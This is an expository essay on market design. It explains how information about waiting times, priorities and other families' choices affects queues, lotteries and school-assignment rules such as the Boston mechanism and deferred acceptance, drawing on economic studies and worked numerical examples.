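If everyone learns which provider is best, they may all be worse off. Suppose two hospitals can each treat half the patients, and every patient would wait up to ten weeks to be treated at the better one. If nobody knows which is better, patients split evenly, nobody waits, and half of them get the better treatment. If everybody knows, the line at the better hospital grows until the wait is ten weeks, which cancels out the benefit of going there. Braverman, Chen and Kannan (2013), in *Optimal Provision-After-Wait in Healthcare*, explain that if all patients have similar preferences, letting them choose gains nothing, and assigning them at random is better because nobody has to wait.

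A patient who alone knows which hospital is better gains from knowing it, because no line has formed there yet. Similarly, in Hirshleifer's example of corn traders, news of the harvest was valuable to one person but not to the community. Braverman and colleagues show that, for a broad class of preferences, assigning patients to two hospitals at random gives at least as high a total gain as any scheme that uses waiting times.

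Information about waiting times can also change who seeks treatment. *Waiting for Dr. Godot* (2023) studies a group of emergency departments that began to display estimated waits online and in waiting rooms. When the displayed wait was 30 minutes longer, 0.4 fewer patients were waiting three hours later. Patients' responses suggest that they have a rough idea of how ill they are. But when the displayed wait was very long, patients of all types stayed away, possibly including some who were very sick.

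### Booking by queue or by lottery

Huang, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Born to wait?*, compared queues and lotteries in a laboratory. Participants in groups of five or seven competed for two or three appointment slots, each worth 400 to 600 units of experimental money to them. They could switch at any time to a paid task, counting dots for 35 units per correct answer, but they couldn't do both at once. Each of the eight rounds lasted eight minutes. The slots became available after four minutes, and one came free again later, as if someone had cancelled.

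Participants spent a lot of time trying to book under the queue, whereas they entered the lottery in a few seconds and went back to work. The earnings they lost while trying to book in the queue far outweighed every other loss. The queue was also no better than the lottery at giving slots to those who valued them most, because most people spent either a few seconds or nearly all their time on booking, largely regardless of what a slot was worth to them.

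Under this design, the queue could do little to make up for the lost time. When five people compete for two slots, choosing the two who value them most raises the total by only 100 units on average compared with a lottery. The group loses more than that if its members together give three fewer correct answers. A queue might do better where people's needs differ more.

Huang and colleagues also tested a system that put half the slots in a queue and half in a lottery, and let participants choose between them. Most chose the lottery. Lottery entrants won slots less often than those who queued but earned more overall. Some people who valued the slots highly chose the queue, which improved the allocation.

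### Who can use a queue

Queues can select the people who want a good most, but they favour those who know when and where to join. Suppose ten people want two appointments, which are worth between 400 and 600 to each, and only three of them know when booking opens. If the two of those three who value the appointments most get them, the appointments are worth 525 each on average. That is more than the 500 from a lottery among all ten, but less than the 573 if everyone knew and the two who valued them most got them. The other seven have no chance of an appointment, however much they need one.

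Speed can matter as much as knowledge. Huang and colleagues describe work by Hakimov and others on scalpers, who book online slots as soon as they appear and resell them. Hakimov and others propose collecting requests over a period and then drawing lots, so that being first is no advantage. This kept scalpers out in the laboratory. It also gives people more time to hear about the slots.

Queues also favour people who lose less income by waiting. Suppose an appointment is worth $60 to Ana, who can earn $30 an hour, and $30 to Ben, who can earn $10 an hour. Ana will wait up to two hours and Ben up to three, so Ben gets it. If Ben is poorer and the planner wants to help him, this may be a reason to prefer a queue to a price, which would favour Ana.

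In *Equitable screening*, Tokarski (2024) asks whether a government can use prices or waits to find out who needs a good while giving equal amounts to people who deserve it equally. He assumes that people deserve more of it if they need it more or are poorer, and that the government can't observe either. Prices alone can't do this, because they favour the rich. Waiting alone favours the poor, but by too much or too little except in special cases. The government can do it by letting people choose between paying more and waiting longer, so that people with little money can wait longer and people with little time can pay more.

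## School assignment when some families know how to play the rules

School districts that let families choose usually can't charge for places at popular schools or make children wait for them. Instead, they ask each family to rank schools and use a rule to assign places based on the rankings. A family that knows which school it wants can miss out by ranking schools in the wrong order, and under some rules the best ranking to submit may differ from the family's true order of preference.

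### How two rules read the same lists

Boston used such a rule until 2005, and economists call it the Boston mechanism. In the first round, each school considers only the children who listed it first. It gives them places in order of priority until it runs out of places or applicants, and these places are final. In the second round, children who still have no place apply to their second choices, which can offer only their remaining places. The rounds continue until every child has a place or has reached the end of their list.

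Boston replaced this rule with deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962. Children still apply to their first choices and schools still pick by priority, but these places are provisional. Each rejected child applies to the next school on their list, which compares the newcomer with the children it is holding and keeps those with the highest priority, whichever round they applied in. A child who loses a provisional place also moves on to their next choice. The places become final once no school rejects anyone.

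Suppose Maya, Noah and Ivy all prefer school A to B and B to C. Each school has one place, and gives Maya priority over Noah and Noah priority over Ivy. If all three list the schools honestly, Ivy ends up at C. Under the Boston mechanism, she can do better by listing B first. She then takes B in the first round, while Noah loses A to Maya. B is already full when Noah applies there in the second round.

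| | Boston, all honest | Boston, only Ivy lists B first | Boston, Noah and Ivy list B first | Deferred acceptance, Ivy lists B first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maya | A | A | A | A |
| Noah | B | C | B | B |
| Ivy | C | B | C | C |

Under deferred acceptance, Ivy gains nothing by listing B first. B admits her provisionally, but Noah has priority over her and takes her place in the second round.

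Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the children. Listing A first doesn't hurt Noah's chances at B, because B admits children by priority, regardless of when they apply. The rule also ensures that no child loses a place at a school to someone with lower priority there, which can easily happen under the Boston mechanism, as it did to Noah.

### The priority that honest families give up

Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, analyze the general case in which some students are sincere and others are sophisticated. They assume that schools rank students without ties and that the sophisticated students know everyone's preferences and priorities. The equilibrium outcomes of the Boston mechanism are then the stable assignments of a modified problem, in which sincere students lose priority to sophisticated ones, but only at schools the sincere students don't rank first.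 An assignment is stable if it wastes no place that a student would want, puts nobody in a school they find unacceptable, and lets no student lose a school to someone with lower priority.

In the example, this means moving Noah behind Ivy at B. With that change, deferred acceptance gives B to Ivy and C to Noah, as the Boston mechanism did.

Pathak and Sönmez also show that every sophisticated student does at least as well in the best Boston equilibrium as under deferred acceptance. But any gain depends on someone else being sincere. If Noah also plans ahead, he lists B first and gets it, and Ivy ends up at C again. Haluk Ergin and Tayfun Sönmez showed in 2006 that when all students are sophisticated and fully informed, the Boston mechanism produces only stable assignments, and no student prefers any of these to the deferred acceptance outcome.

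Students who rank schools sincerely can do better under the Boston mechanism than under deferred acceptance. If a child's favourite school is the second choice of children with higher priority, she will keep her place there under the Boston mechanism but might lose it to them under deferred acceptance.

Ivy has a reason to keep what she knows to herself. Gonczarowski, Yin and Zhang (2024) point out in *Multi-District School Choice* that this may explain why informed parents' groups don't share their advice more widely.

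### What Boston's records showed

In October 2003, after a newspaper article criticised its school assignment rule, the Boston school district invited four economists to a meeting. Its staff were willing to believe that families might be listing schools strategically, but wanted evidence from the district's own data. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) reports what the data showed.

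Families could list up to five schools. At most schools, half the places went first to children who were already guaranteed a place there, then to those with a brother or sister at the school (starting with those who lived within walking distance), then to other children within walking distance, then to everyone else. Walking distance did not count for the other half. A lottery number broke ties.

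The district told parents to "consider choosing less popular schools" for a better chance at their first choice. The West Zone Parents Group, a volunteer organisation, gave more precise advice. At a meeting in October 2003, it suggested that parents either rank an undersubscribed school they liked first, or rank a popular school first and a safe one second.

This advice warns in particular against listing overdemanded schools both first and second. A school is overdemanded if more students list it first than it has places. Such a school fills up in the first round, so nobody who lists it second can get in, and meanwhile other children take places at the family's third choice. Listing two overdemanded schools at the top is therefore a mistake whatever the family's true preferences are, so it is visible in the records.

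Many families avoided listing a popular school second. The Lyndon elementary school had 50 places, and 151 students listed it first while 45 listed it second. Quincy had 112 places, and the numbers were 187 and 35. The drop from first to second choices was much smaller at less popular schools in the same zones. When the economists asked whether every family near the Lyndon ranked it first, officials said of course not, because nobody could get in without priority.

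Of the 15,135 students who applied in the main round for 2001–02, 2,910 (19 per cent) made the mistake of putting two overdemanded schools at the top of their lists. Of these, 782 (27 per cent) got none of the schools they had listed, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of other applicants. This comparison overstates the harm from the mistake, because more than a third of all the students had a guaranteed place at a school, and many of them listed only that school.

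Rerunning the assignment with a single change gives a better measure. If the 782 had left out their second choice, 63 of them would have got a school on their list. That is well under 1 per cent of all applicants, so the mistake did little direct harm. The figure is a minimum, though, because it includes only a mistake that no family could have wanted to make. If the 782 had left out their first choice instead, 308 would have got a place, but some of those families may have thought their first choice worth the risk. The unassigned students who stayed in the district ended up at schools that were worse, by observable measures, than those they had listed.

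The families who made the mistake may have lacked information rather than skill. At overdemanded schools that took children from the whole city, the number of students listing a school second was little or no lower than the number listing it first. At the Timilty middle school, 618 students listed it first, 536 second and 388 third. It had 263 places, so the more than 900 students who listed it second or third had no chance of getting in. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues suggest that these parents lacked the support of neighbourhood groups, which mostly discussed local schools. Figures on past demand were public, but families had to know that they mattered.

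### The vote for equal access

Under the Boston mechanism, parents listed schools partly according to what they thought they could get. The share of students who got the school they had listed first, between 77 and 86 per cent at each stage, was therefore not a reliable measure of the mechanism's success. One father, who had been through the process 12 times with four children, told a public hearing in June 2005 that he had to advise other parents, "don't make your first choice your first choice". He said that parents who worked out the system became angry and that those who didn't were hurt by it.

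Thomas Payzant, the superintendent, argued in a memo that a strategy-proof rule "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who strategised badly or not at all. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues describe this as equal access, and believe it was the first time that strategy-proofness had become a matter of public policy. The rule would also give the district honest lists, showing which schools families really wanted.

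Parents might have gone on strategising out of habit, so the economists applied the new rules to the lists parents had already submitted. Among elementary school applicants, 73.7 per cent would have got their first listed choice under deferred acceptance, compared with 77.9 per cent under the existing rule, so the change would do little damage even if parents adjusted slowly.

A local task force had preferred another strategy-proof rule, top trading cycles, which in effect lets children swap priorities. Suppose Maya has top priority at the school Noah wants, and he has top priority at the school she wants. Deferred acceptance can leave each of them at the school where they have priority, because a third child also wants the school Noah wants and ranks above him there. Top trading cycles lets Maya and Noah swap. The result is efficient for the students but not stable, because Noah gets a seat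 at a school where the third child has higher priority. Payzant thought that some priorities, such as those for siblings, shouldn't be tradable.

The School Committee voted unanimously for deferred acceptance on 20 July 2005, as Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues report. England banned the Boston mechanism in 2007 and Chicago reformed its school assignment in 2009, according to Sönmez's *Minimalist Market Design* (2023).

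### When strategic lists help everyone

*Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025) quotes a parent who complained that the new system "takes away the little power that parents have to prioritize". There is a serious argument behind this complaint, because under deferred acceptance a family can say which school it likes best but not how much it would mind missing out on that school.

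Now suppose that the schools have no priorities and draw lots when too many children apply. Maya, Noah and Ivy still rank A, B and C in that order, but Ivy likes B almost as much as A.

| | Value of A, B, C | Expected value, deferred acceptance | Expected value, Boston equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maya | 10, 4, 0 | 4.67 | 5 |
| Noah | 10, 4, 0 | 4.67 | 5 |
| Ivy | 10, 8, 0 | 6 | 8 |

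Deferred acceptance gives each child a one-in-three chance of each school. Under the Boston mechanism, Maya and Noah do best to list A first whatever the others do. Ivy then gets B for certain by listing it first, which is worth 8 to her, compared with 6 if she joins the lottery for A. This raises Maya's and Noah's chances of getting A from a third to a half. All three are better off than under deferred acceptance, and their values add up to 18 instead of 15.33.

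This time Ivy's strategy doesn't hurt those who list their schools honestly. Maya and Noah do that anyway, so they don't need to understand the rules.

The example is a variant of the one Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda used to argue for unequal chances. Their general theorem, published in 2011, covers any number of schools and places. It shows that every student does at least as well in the Boston equilibrium as under deferred acceptance if all students rank the schools alike, only each student knows how strongly they prefer one school to another, schools have no priorities, and students with the same preferences behave alike.

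In the proof that Che and colleagues set out, a student can copy the other students by ignoring her own preferences and picking a list at random, with each list as likely as it is among them. This gives her the average student's chance of getting each school, which is the number of its places divided by the number of students. Deferred acceptance gives her the same chances. Her equilibrium list must be at least as good for her as copying, so it must also be at least as good as deferred acceptance.

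The theorem is narrow. Troyan found that when schools give some students priority, the advantage holds only on average, before students know their own preferences. Che and colleagues say it's unknown how far the result extends to students who rank schools differently.

A family with money can also upset it. Suppose Ivy's parents could send her to a private school worth 7 to her. If she enters the lottery for A and ends up with C, she can go there instead. The lottery is now worth 8.33 to her, more than the 8 she gets from B, so she enters it, and Maya and Noah drop back to 4.67. Under this rule, having a good fallback gives a family a better chance at the best public school.

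Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda have since proposed a compromise called choice-augmented deferred acceptance, in which each student ranks the schools and also names one as a target. Deferred acceptance then runs as usual, except that each school breaks ties in favour of students who targeted it. In the example with lotteries, Maya and Noah would target A and Ivy would target B, and their expected values are again 5, 5 and 8. In the earlier example, where priorities have no ties, targets have no effect and Noah keeps B. Ranking the schools honestly is always best, so inside knowledge can help families only in choosing a target.

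### Being known to be sincere

If schools break ties by lottery, students can even benefit from being sincere. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) gives an example in which three students compete for two places, one at a school each values at 3 and one at a school each values at 2. The student who gets neither place gets nothing.

If all three are sophisticated, there is an equilibrium in which each lists the better school first 80 per cent of the time and has an expected payoff of 1.67. If everyone knows instead that Maya is sincere and will always list the better school first, the lottery there is more crowded, so the other two list it first only 60 per cent of the time. Maya's expected payoff is then 1.80, and each of the others expects 1.60.

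Maya gains because her rivals believe that she will always list the better school. If she did so without their knowing, they would behave as before and she would get 1.67, the same as if she had been sophisticated. A group is more likely than one child to have such a reputation. Babaioff and colleagues show that a whole population can gain from a reputation for sincerity, for example if other families can recognise its members by where they live.

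This can't happen with strict priorities. Noah's sincerity didn't scare Ivy away from B. It told her that B was free.

Even with lotteries, students can lose more than they gain by being sincere. In another of their examples, many students compete for one place at an excellent school and one at a decent school, and nearly all of them will end up at an ordinary one. The sophisticated students list one of the two good schools first and the ordinary school second, which guarantees them a place at the ordinary school if their first choice rejects them. A sincere student has slightly better odds at the excellent school, but she wastes her second choice on the decent school, which is already full, and then finds that the ordinary one is full too. With large numbers of students, she does about 5 per cent worse than if she had been sophisticated.

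Sophisticated students can also do worse under the Boston mechanism than under deferred acceptance. Suppose four students want a school worth 4 that has one place. Two are sincere and want no other school. The other two are sophisticated and would also accept a school worth 3, which also has one place. Under the Boston mechanism, the sophisticated students do best by applying to the second school first. They expect 1.5 each, and the sincere students expect 2 each. Under deferred acceptance, the sophisticated students can try for the first school without giving up their chance at the second, so they expect 2.5 each and the sincere students expect only 1.

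Babaioff and colleagues prove that in large markets with random preferences and lotteries, a constant share of students would rather be sincere and a constant share would rather be sophisticated. Some students of each type do better under the Boston mechanism and some under deferred acceptance. Babaioff and colleagues still think that a district that cares mainly about fairness should usually choose deferred acceptance, because most families can learn to avoid a crowded school much more easily than they can gain a reputation for sincerity.

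### Estimates from four cities

Field studies disagree in much the way that this theory allows. Babaioff and colleagues list several of them:

| City | Compared with deferred acceptance, the Boston mechanism or a variant |
| --- | --- |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts | helped both groups, and sophisticated students more |
| Barcelona | had similar effects to those in Cambridge |
| Beijing (one neighbourhood) | favoured sincere students relative to sophisticated ones |
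| Amsterdam | left students worse off on average |

Beijing is the only case they know of in which sincere students came out relatively better. In Cambridge and Barcelona, both groups gained, which fits the efficiency argument, but the gains were unequal, which fits the fairness argument.

All such estimates depend on a judgement about what families really wanted, which strategic lists conceal. A family that gets its first listed school may have loved it or settled for it. Researchers usually infer preferences by assuming something about how well families understood their chances of admission, and the results can depend on that assumption. Adam Kapor and others argue that families' beliefs about demand may be wrong, and that these mistakes could make the Boston mechanism worse than deferred acceptance. If so, studies that assume accurate beliefs will tend to overstate how well the Boston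 mechanism works.

### Families who can change district

Some families can also choose which district to apply to, by moving house or using a false address. A 2005 report estimated that between 7.8 and 12 per cent of high school students in Berkeley, California, lived outside the district. Gonczarowski and colleagues add such families to Pathak and Sönmez's model and find that two of its conclusions can reverse.

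Suppose a city has two schools, P and Q, with one place each. Rosa is sincere and prefers P to Q. Sam is sophisticated and prefers Q to P. Tess, who is also sophisticated, likes Q best but could go to a school in the next district instead. P gives Sam priority over Rosa. Q ranks Rosa first, then Tess, then Sam.

Under the Boston mechanism, Tess lists Q first and gets it, because Rosa doesn't apply there in the first round. Sam gets P, and Rosa gets no place. Under deferred acceptance, Tess would displace Sam from Q, Sam would displace Rosa from P, and Rosa would then displace Tess from Q. Tess foresees this and applies to the next district, so Sam and Rosa both get their first choices, with Sam at Q. Sam therefore prefers deferred acceptance, which is strategy-proof, even though he is sophisticated.

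The other reversal is that a sophisticated student may want a sincere one to learn the rules. A sincere student may stay in a district where she can get only a school she ranks low. If she understood her chances, she would apply to another district and free a place for someone else. In large random markets, a constant share of sophisticated students would each gain from teaching some particular sincere student, but a parents' group has no obvious way to find that student. Gonczarowski and colleagues add that cases like Sam's may be rare, and they don't present their results as a defence of the Boston mechanism.

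### How many facts it takes to be sure of a place

The Boston mechanism rewards information partly because so little of it is enough. Feng and Liu (2024), in *Informational Size in School Choice*, count how many entries in other people's rankings and in schools' priority lists a student would need to see, in the worst case, to be certain of a particular school. (They call this number informational size, but it is unrelated to McLean and Postlewaite's measure of the same name.)

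Suppose four students compete for four places, one at each school, and Dave wants to be sure of his favourite. Under the Boston mechanism, he needs to know three facts, the first choices of the other three students. He gets his favourite if none of them listed it first. Under serial dictatorship, a common alternative, students choose in an order drawn by lot. If Dave is last, he needs to know the first student's top choice, the second's top two and the third's top three, which makes six facts.

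Feng and Liu prove that families also need fewer facts to predict and check their results under the Boston mechanism than under deferred acceptance or top trading cycles. They suggest that this helps explain the Boston mechanism's popularity. The advantage is doubtful for less informed families, however. Ivy needed only two facts to take B from Noah: that he and Maya would list A first. A family may need many facts to predict where its child will go under deferred acceptance, but it needs none to fill in the form. Feng and Liu note that a student who needs less information to secure a school is more inclined to strategise.

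Their measure has the same drawback when districts limit how many schools a family can list. Shorter lists reduce the number of facts a student needs, but they also make deferred acceptance easier to manipulate, because a family that can list only three schools has to consider which ones might admit its child.

### What people do when they have to choose

The efficiency case for the Boston mechanism assumes that people find the equilibrium. Featherstone and Niederle (2016), in *Boston versus deferred acceptance in an interim setting*, tested this with groups of five Stanford undergraduates. Three were "Top" students, who had priority at every school over the two "Average" students. The Gold school had two places, and Silver and Bronze had one each. Every student earned 100 points for a place at Gold, 67 for Silver, 25 for Bronze and nothing if they missed out.

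Under the Boston mechanism, Average students should give up on Gold and list Silver first. Silver then fills up in the first round, so Top students should list Gold first and Bronze second. The West Zone parents taught each other the same strategy. The Average students learned theirs almost at once, and in the last five of 15 rounds they listed the schools honestly only 1.4 per cent of the time. The Top students found theirs much harder. Only 27 per cent of their lists skipped Silver, and 66 per cent were honest. As a result, they got no school 17 per cent of the time, despite having priority everywhere. The five students never all played the equilibrium in the same round in any of the seven sessions.

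The participants were students at a selective university who had full information about the distribution of preferences and many attempts. Parents usually know less and have one attempt per child. The experiment therefore weakens the argument that strategic lists will produce the gains the theory predicts.

In a second set of rounds, each student's preferences and each school's priorities were random. Honesty is then an equilibrium even under the Boston mechanism, since nobody can tell which schools will be popular. Students were about as honest under the Boston mechanism as under deferred acceptance, and the Boston mechanism gave them better places. If everyone is honest in this setting, 61 per cent get their first choice under the Boston mechanism and 33 per cent under deferred acceptance, and a fifth get no place under each rule. Featherstone and Niederle conclude that a rule that isn't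 strategy-proof can still treat naive students fairly if the designer knows the local conditions and fits the rule to them. They don't recommend the Boston mechanism in general.

Strategy-proof rules don't make everyone honest either. When the same experiment used deferred acceptance with the Gold, Silver and Bronze schools, 92 per cent of the Top students' lists were honest but only 63 per cent of the Average students'. The dishonest lists did no harm there, because Average students could get only Bronze and only had to list it. Researchers have also found people misreporting their preferences in the American matching system for new doctors and in college admissions, which used versions of deferred acceptance.

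Such mistakes can keep students out of schools they prefer. If Maya follows the old Boston advice under deferred acceptance and lists B first to be safe, she gets B, although she would have gotten A by listing it first. Under the strategy-proof rule, Ivy can no longer gain from Noah's honesty, but Maya still has to know and believe that it is safe to rank schools honestly.

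## Assignment when learning about the options is costly

Even if Maya believes it is safe to rank schools honestly, she still has to know which one she prefers. In the standard model of school choice, as Che and colleagues set it out, every student has a fixed ranking from the start. Real families have to work theirs out by visiting schools, talking to other parents and comparing courses, and some have less time for this than others. Neal and Root (2023) point to a growing literature suggesting that parents may not know enough about their options to rank them.

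Artemov and Pan (2026), in *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice*, study an example with three students and two schools. School A has one place, worth 30 to any student. School B has room for everybody and is worth 40 to a student it suits and 10 to a student it doesn't. Each student has a 50% chance of being suited to B, independently of the others, and has to spend time or money to find out. The district draws lots to decide the order in which the students choose.

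B is worth 25 on average, so a student who hasn't looked into it will choose A. If nobody looks into it, each student can expect 26.7 before the draw. Suppose Maya's parents have time to visit B, but Noah's and Ivy's don't. All three choose honestly and have the same odds in the draw, yet Maya can expect 28.3 and the other two 27.1 each.

Nobody has gained from understanding the rules better, so the district has given these families equal access in the sense Boston's officials had in mind. But the preferences that Noah and Ivy honestly report are based on a guess, while Maya's are not.

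### A visit that frees a place

Suppose the draw puts Maya first, Noah second and Ivy last. If Maya learns nothing, she takes A. If she visits B, half the time she finds that it suits her and gets 40 instead of 30. The visit is therefore worth 5 to her, before subtracting its cost. Noah and Ivy also gain a little from it.

If Maya has visited B, she chooses it half the time, leaving Noah a choice between the schools. A visit is therefore worth 2.5 to him. If she hasn't visited, she always takes A, and a visit is worth nothing to him. Ivy has a choice only if Maya and Noah both turn A down. If both have visited B, this happens a quarter of the time, and a visit is worth 1.25 to her. Otherwise it is worth nothing.

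Maya doesn't take the others' gains into account. Her visit raises Noah's expected outcome from 25 to 27.5 even if he never looks into B. If a visit cost 6, she wouldn't make one, although it would raise the three students' total by 7.5. In an auction with private values, bidders have the right incentive to learn because the price reflects what others lose when they win, but students receive no payment for leaving a place free.

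Artemov argued earlier, in *Assignment mechanisms* (2021), that too few applicants learn about schools under a strategy-proof rule, and that subsidies can make some applicants better off and none worse off. In the example with a cost of 6, Maya would visit if she received a subsidy of slightly more than 1.

More learning doesn't always free places, though. Ho (2025), in *Matching Under Preference Uncertainty*, shows that every applicant can end up worse off when applicants become better informed, because changes in their preferences also affect how hard each college is to get into. The example of Rosa, Sam and Tess from the last section can be adapted to show something similar. Suppose Tess at first prefers a third school, which has plenty of room, so Rosa and Sam both get their first choices, P and Q. A free open day then convinces Tess that Q would suit her better. Under deferred acceptance,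 her application to Q sets off the same chain of rejections as before. Tess still ends up at the third school, and Rosa and Sam lose their first choices.

This chain requires schools to rank students differently. Ho finds that even full information guarantees an efficient outcome only if all colleges rank applicants in the same order, as A and B do.

### Telling students where they stand

A visit is worth more to a student who knows she is near the front of the queue, so it matters what the district discloses and when. New York City kept secret the lottery numbers that break ties between applicants until February 2022, when it began showing them to families after a campaign by parents. Queensland used to report school-leavers' results in 25 broad bands and now reports a precise rank. By contrast, Toronto didn't release the lottery numbers when it replaced auditions and report cards at its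 specialised schools with a lottery. In India, medical and engineering applicants know their exam results but can't easily tell which colleges will take them, so an industry of "college predictors" estimates their chances from past admissions.

In theory, telling students everything isn't always best. Suppose a visit costs each student 3. With full disclosure, Maya visits B because the visit is worth 5 to her, but Noah and Ivy don't. The three students' total is then 84.5 after costs. With no disclosure, a visit is worth at most 2.9 to any of them, so nobody visits and the total is 80.

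The district could instead tell Maya and Noah only that they are in the top two, and tell Ivy that she is last. If each of the top two expects the other to visit, a visit is worth 5 or 2.5 with equal probability, which averages 3.75. Both visit, and the total rises to 85.25. When all three students have the same cost, this partial disclosure does better than full disclosure if the cost is between 2.5 and 3.75, but not otherwise.

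The extra 0.75 is Ivy's gain of 1.25 minus Noah's loss of 0.5. Noah gives up 3 to make a visit that is worth only 2.5 to someone in second place, and Ivy gains because he sometimes leaves A to her. He makes the visit only because he doesn't know that he is second, which seems a questionable way for a district to treat a family.

The gain also depends on what the top two expect of each other. If each thinks the other won't visit, a visit is worth only 2.5, so neither visits and the total falls back to 80. Artemov and Pan compare the policies at their best equilibria. At the worst equilibria, full disclosure does at least as well as partial disclosure at every common cost they tried.

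### What happened in the laboratory

Artemov and Pan tested the three policies on 180 participants at the University of Melbourne, with payoffs in Australian dollars. Each participant knew what learning would cost the other two members of their group, and stated the highest cost at which they would learn about B. The researchers then calculated the total payoff for every possible group of three. The table gives the average totals when all three members had the same cost, next to the theory's prediction for the best equilibrium. If nobody learns, the total is 80.

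| Cost of learning | Full disclosure: predicted | Observed | Partial disclosure: predicted | Observed | No disclosure: predicted | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.80 | 87.65 | 84.77 | 87.65 | 83.53 | 87.10 | 82.88 |
| 2.60 | 84.90 | 82.54 | 86.05 | 81.02 | 84.70 | 80.39 |
| 3.00 | 84.50 | 81.39 | 85.25 | 80.79 | 80.00 | 79.87 |

Full disclosure did best. Its average total was higher than that of partial disclosure in 26 of the 27 combinations of costs the researchers tested, although the theory favoured partial disclosure in 18 of the 27 and predicted a tie in the other nine. The difference was statistically significant in only 13 of the 26, and in none of the three in the table. The evidence against telling students nothing is stronger, since full disclosure beat it by a statistically significant margin in 21 of the 27.

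The ranking of the three policies stayed the same in another part of the experiment, where computers played the other two students and participants knew what the computers had decided. This is evidence against the explanation that participants settled into a bad equilibrium because they expected the others not to learn.

Participants seem to have done better under full disclosure because they made fewer mistakes. When students ahead of you learn, your chance of getting A goes up, so you have more reason to learn too. Under full disclosure, 40 per cent of participants responded in that direction, compared with 33 per cent under partial disclosure and 19 per cent under none. These figures leave out students who knew they were first, since the others' decisions don't affect them. With no disclosure, slightly more people responded in the opposite direction than in the right one.

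Many participants offered too much or too little to learn about B even when the researchers told them their chance of getting A, so these mistakes did not depend on the other students. About 17 per cent offered money even when that chance was zero and the information was useless. Yet 94 per cent of participants' choices of school were correct.

Artemov and Pan conclude that districts should disclose priorities early enough to guide families' research and help families interpret them. In 2024, New York began telling applicants whether their chance at each high school programme was high, medium or low, and some families found the categories confusing.

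The experiment is probably better evidence of how difficult the reasoning is than of how large the benefit would be in a real district. There were only two schools, and participants learned either everything about B or nothing. Real families also choose which schools to research, and knowing their chances might save them from visiting schools they can't get into.

### Choosing in turn

The students would do better than under any of these policies if they could wait for their turn before deciding whether to visit B. Noah would visit only if Maya had left A free, and Ivy only if both Maya and Noah had. With a cost of 3, every student who could still get A would visit B, because the visit would be worth 5 to them. By the same arithmetic as before, the total would be 87.25.

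Choosing in turn is called serial dictatorship, which the last section mentioned as a common alternative to the Boston mechanism. *Serial dictatorship* (Bade, 2015) compares it, when learning one's own preferences is costly, with all the other strategy-proof rules under which nobody can change someone else's outcome without changing their own. For each of these other rules, there is some situation in which a form of choosing in turn would leave everyone at least as well off and someone better off. None of them ever improves in this way on choosing in turn with an order fixed in advance.

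In her simplest example, Ana and Ben each hold a room and swap only if both agree. Ana's room is worth either 8 or 0 to each of them, with equal probability, and the two values are independent. Ben's room is worth 2 to both of them. Ben knows what Ana's room is worth to him, but Ana would have to spend 0.8 to find out what it is worth to her.

If Ana finds out that her room is worth nothing to her, she will want to swap, but Ben will agree only half the time. Learning would therefore give her 3.7 on average after the cost, while keeping the room without learning gives her 4. She keeps it, and Ben gets 2. If Ana instead has first choice of both rooms, she can always act on what she learns. She then spends the 0.8 to learn and expects 4.2 after that cost, and Ben expects 3 because he sometimes gets her room.

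The swapping rule goes wrong because Ana has to decide whether to learn without knowing whether she will have a choice. Someone choosing in turn knows exactly what is on offer. For the same reason, *Descending Price Optimally Coordinates Search* suggests that colleges should have students choose dormitory rooms one after another, so that nobody wastes time inspecting rooms that are already taken. Having people choose one after another is harder in a city with thousands of applicants, but Bade finds that choosing in turn is also the best of these rules when everyone has to hand in a list at the same time.

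Bade's result doesn't mean that people learn as much as would be best for the group. If visiting B costs 6, Maya won't visit it even if she has first choice. Choosing in turn passes Bade's test because making Maya visit would leave her worse off.

The result also assumes that one person's tastes reveal nothing about another's. In one of Bade's examples, two people always prefer different rooms, but only one of them can find out who prefers which. The other expects a payoff of 2 from choosing first and 3 from choosing second, so he would rather go second.

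### When the last person matters

Choosing in turn disadvantages whoever goes last. Harless and Manjunath (2018), in *Learning Matters*, compare it with top trading cycles, which lets people swap what they hold, and find that top trading cycles does better when the welfare measure gives weight to equality.

Suppose one of two rooms is worth 6 to Ana and the other 2. Each room is equally likely to be the one she prefers, and she must spend 0.5 to find out which it is. The same is true of Ben, whose preference is independent of hers. If Ana chooses first, she learns her preference and expects 5.5, while Ben takes the other room without learning his and expects 4. If instead each starts with one room and they swap when both want to, each gains from learning if the other learns too, and each then expects 4.5. The total falls from 9.5 to 9 because both now spend 0.5 on learning, but the worse-off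 person expects more.

This depends on when we judge the outcome. If the co-op tossed a coin for first choice, Ana and Ben would each expect 4.75 before the toss, which is more than trading gives them. Someone who thinks a fair toss makes the result fair will prefer choosing in turn, while someone who cares about what each person ends up with may prefer trading.

### Waiting for someone else to decide

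Artemov and Pan describe work by Immorlica and co-authors, who found that students benefit from knowing which universities would take them before they research any. But if every student waits to see what the others do, nobody starts researching.

Another of Bade's examples has a similar trap. Ana's room is equally likely to be worth 8 or 0 to her, and Ben's is worth 3 to her. Ben's values are the same, with the rooms reversed. Each can learn what their own room is worth to them at a cost of 0.1. If both learn, they swap when each finds their own room is worth 0, and each expects 4.65. But if Ben doesn't learn, he won't swap, because he expects his own room to be worth 4 to him. Ana then gains nothing by learning, and the same holds for Ben if Ana doesn't learn. Both may therefore keep their rooms without learning, and each expects 4.

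A fixed order avoids this, because the first person has nobody to wait for. In 2023, Hakimov, Kübler and Pan published an experiment that compared choosing in turn with submitting lists all at once. They also tested telling students each school's cutoff, the lowest priority that would get a student in. Artemov and Pan report that both choosing in turn and knowing the cutoffs could improve welfare by steering students' research towards schools they could still get into. Choosing in turn also brought participants closer to the best amount of research.

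The assignment rule also affects what people want to learn. Chen and He showed theoretically that only the Boston mechanism gives students a reason to learn both how strongly they prefer one school to another and what other families want. They also showed that either the Boston mechanism or deferred acceptance may produce higher welfare than the other. In their experiment, participants paid significantly more for information under the Boston mechanism, and generally bought too much of it.

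A district that adopts a strategy-proof rule can save families the effort of studying their rivals. But Artemov found in an earlier paper that such a rule may also lead them to learn less about the schools, in which case more of them will crowd into the school with the best reputation.

### The curse of acceptance

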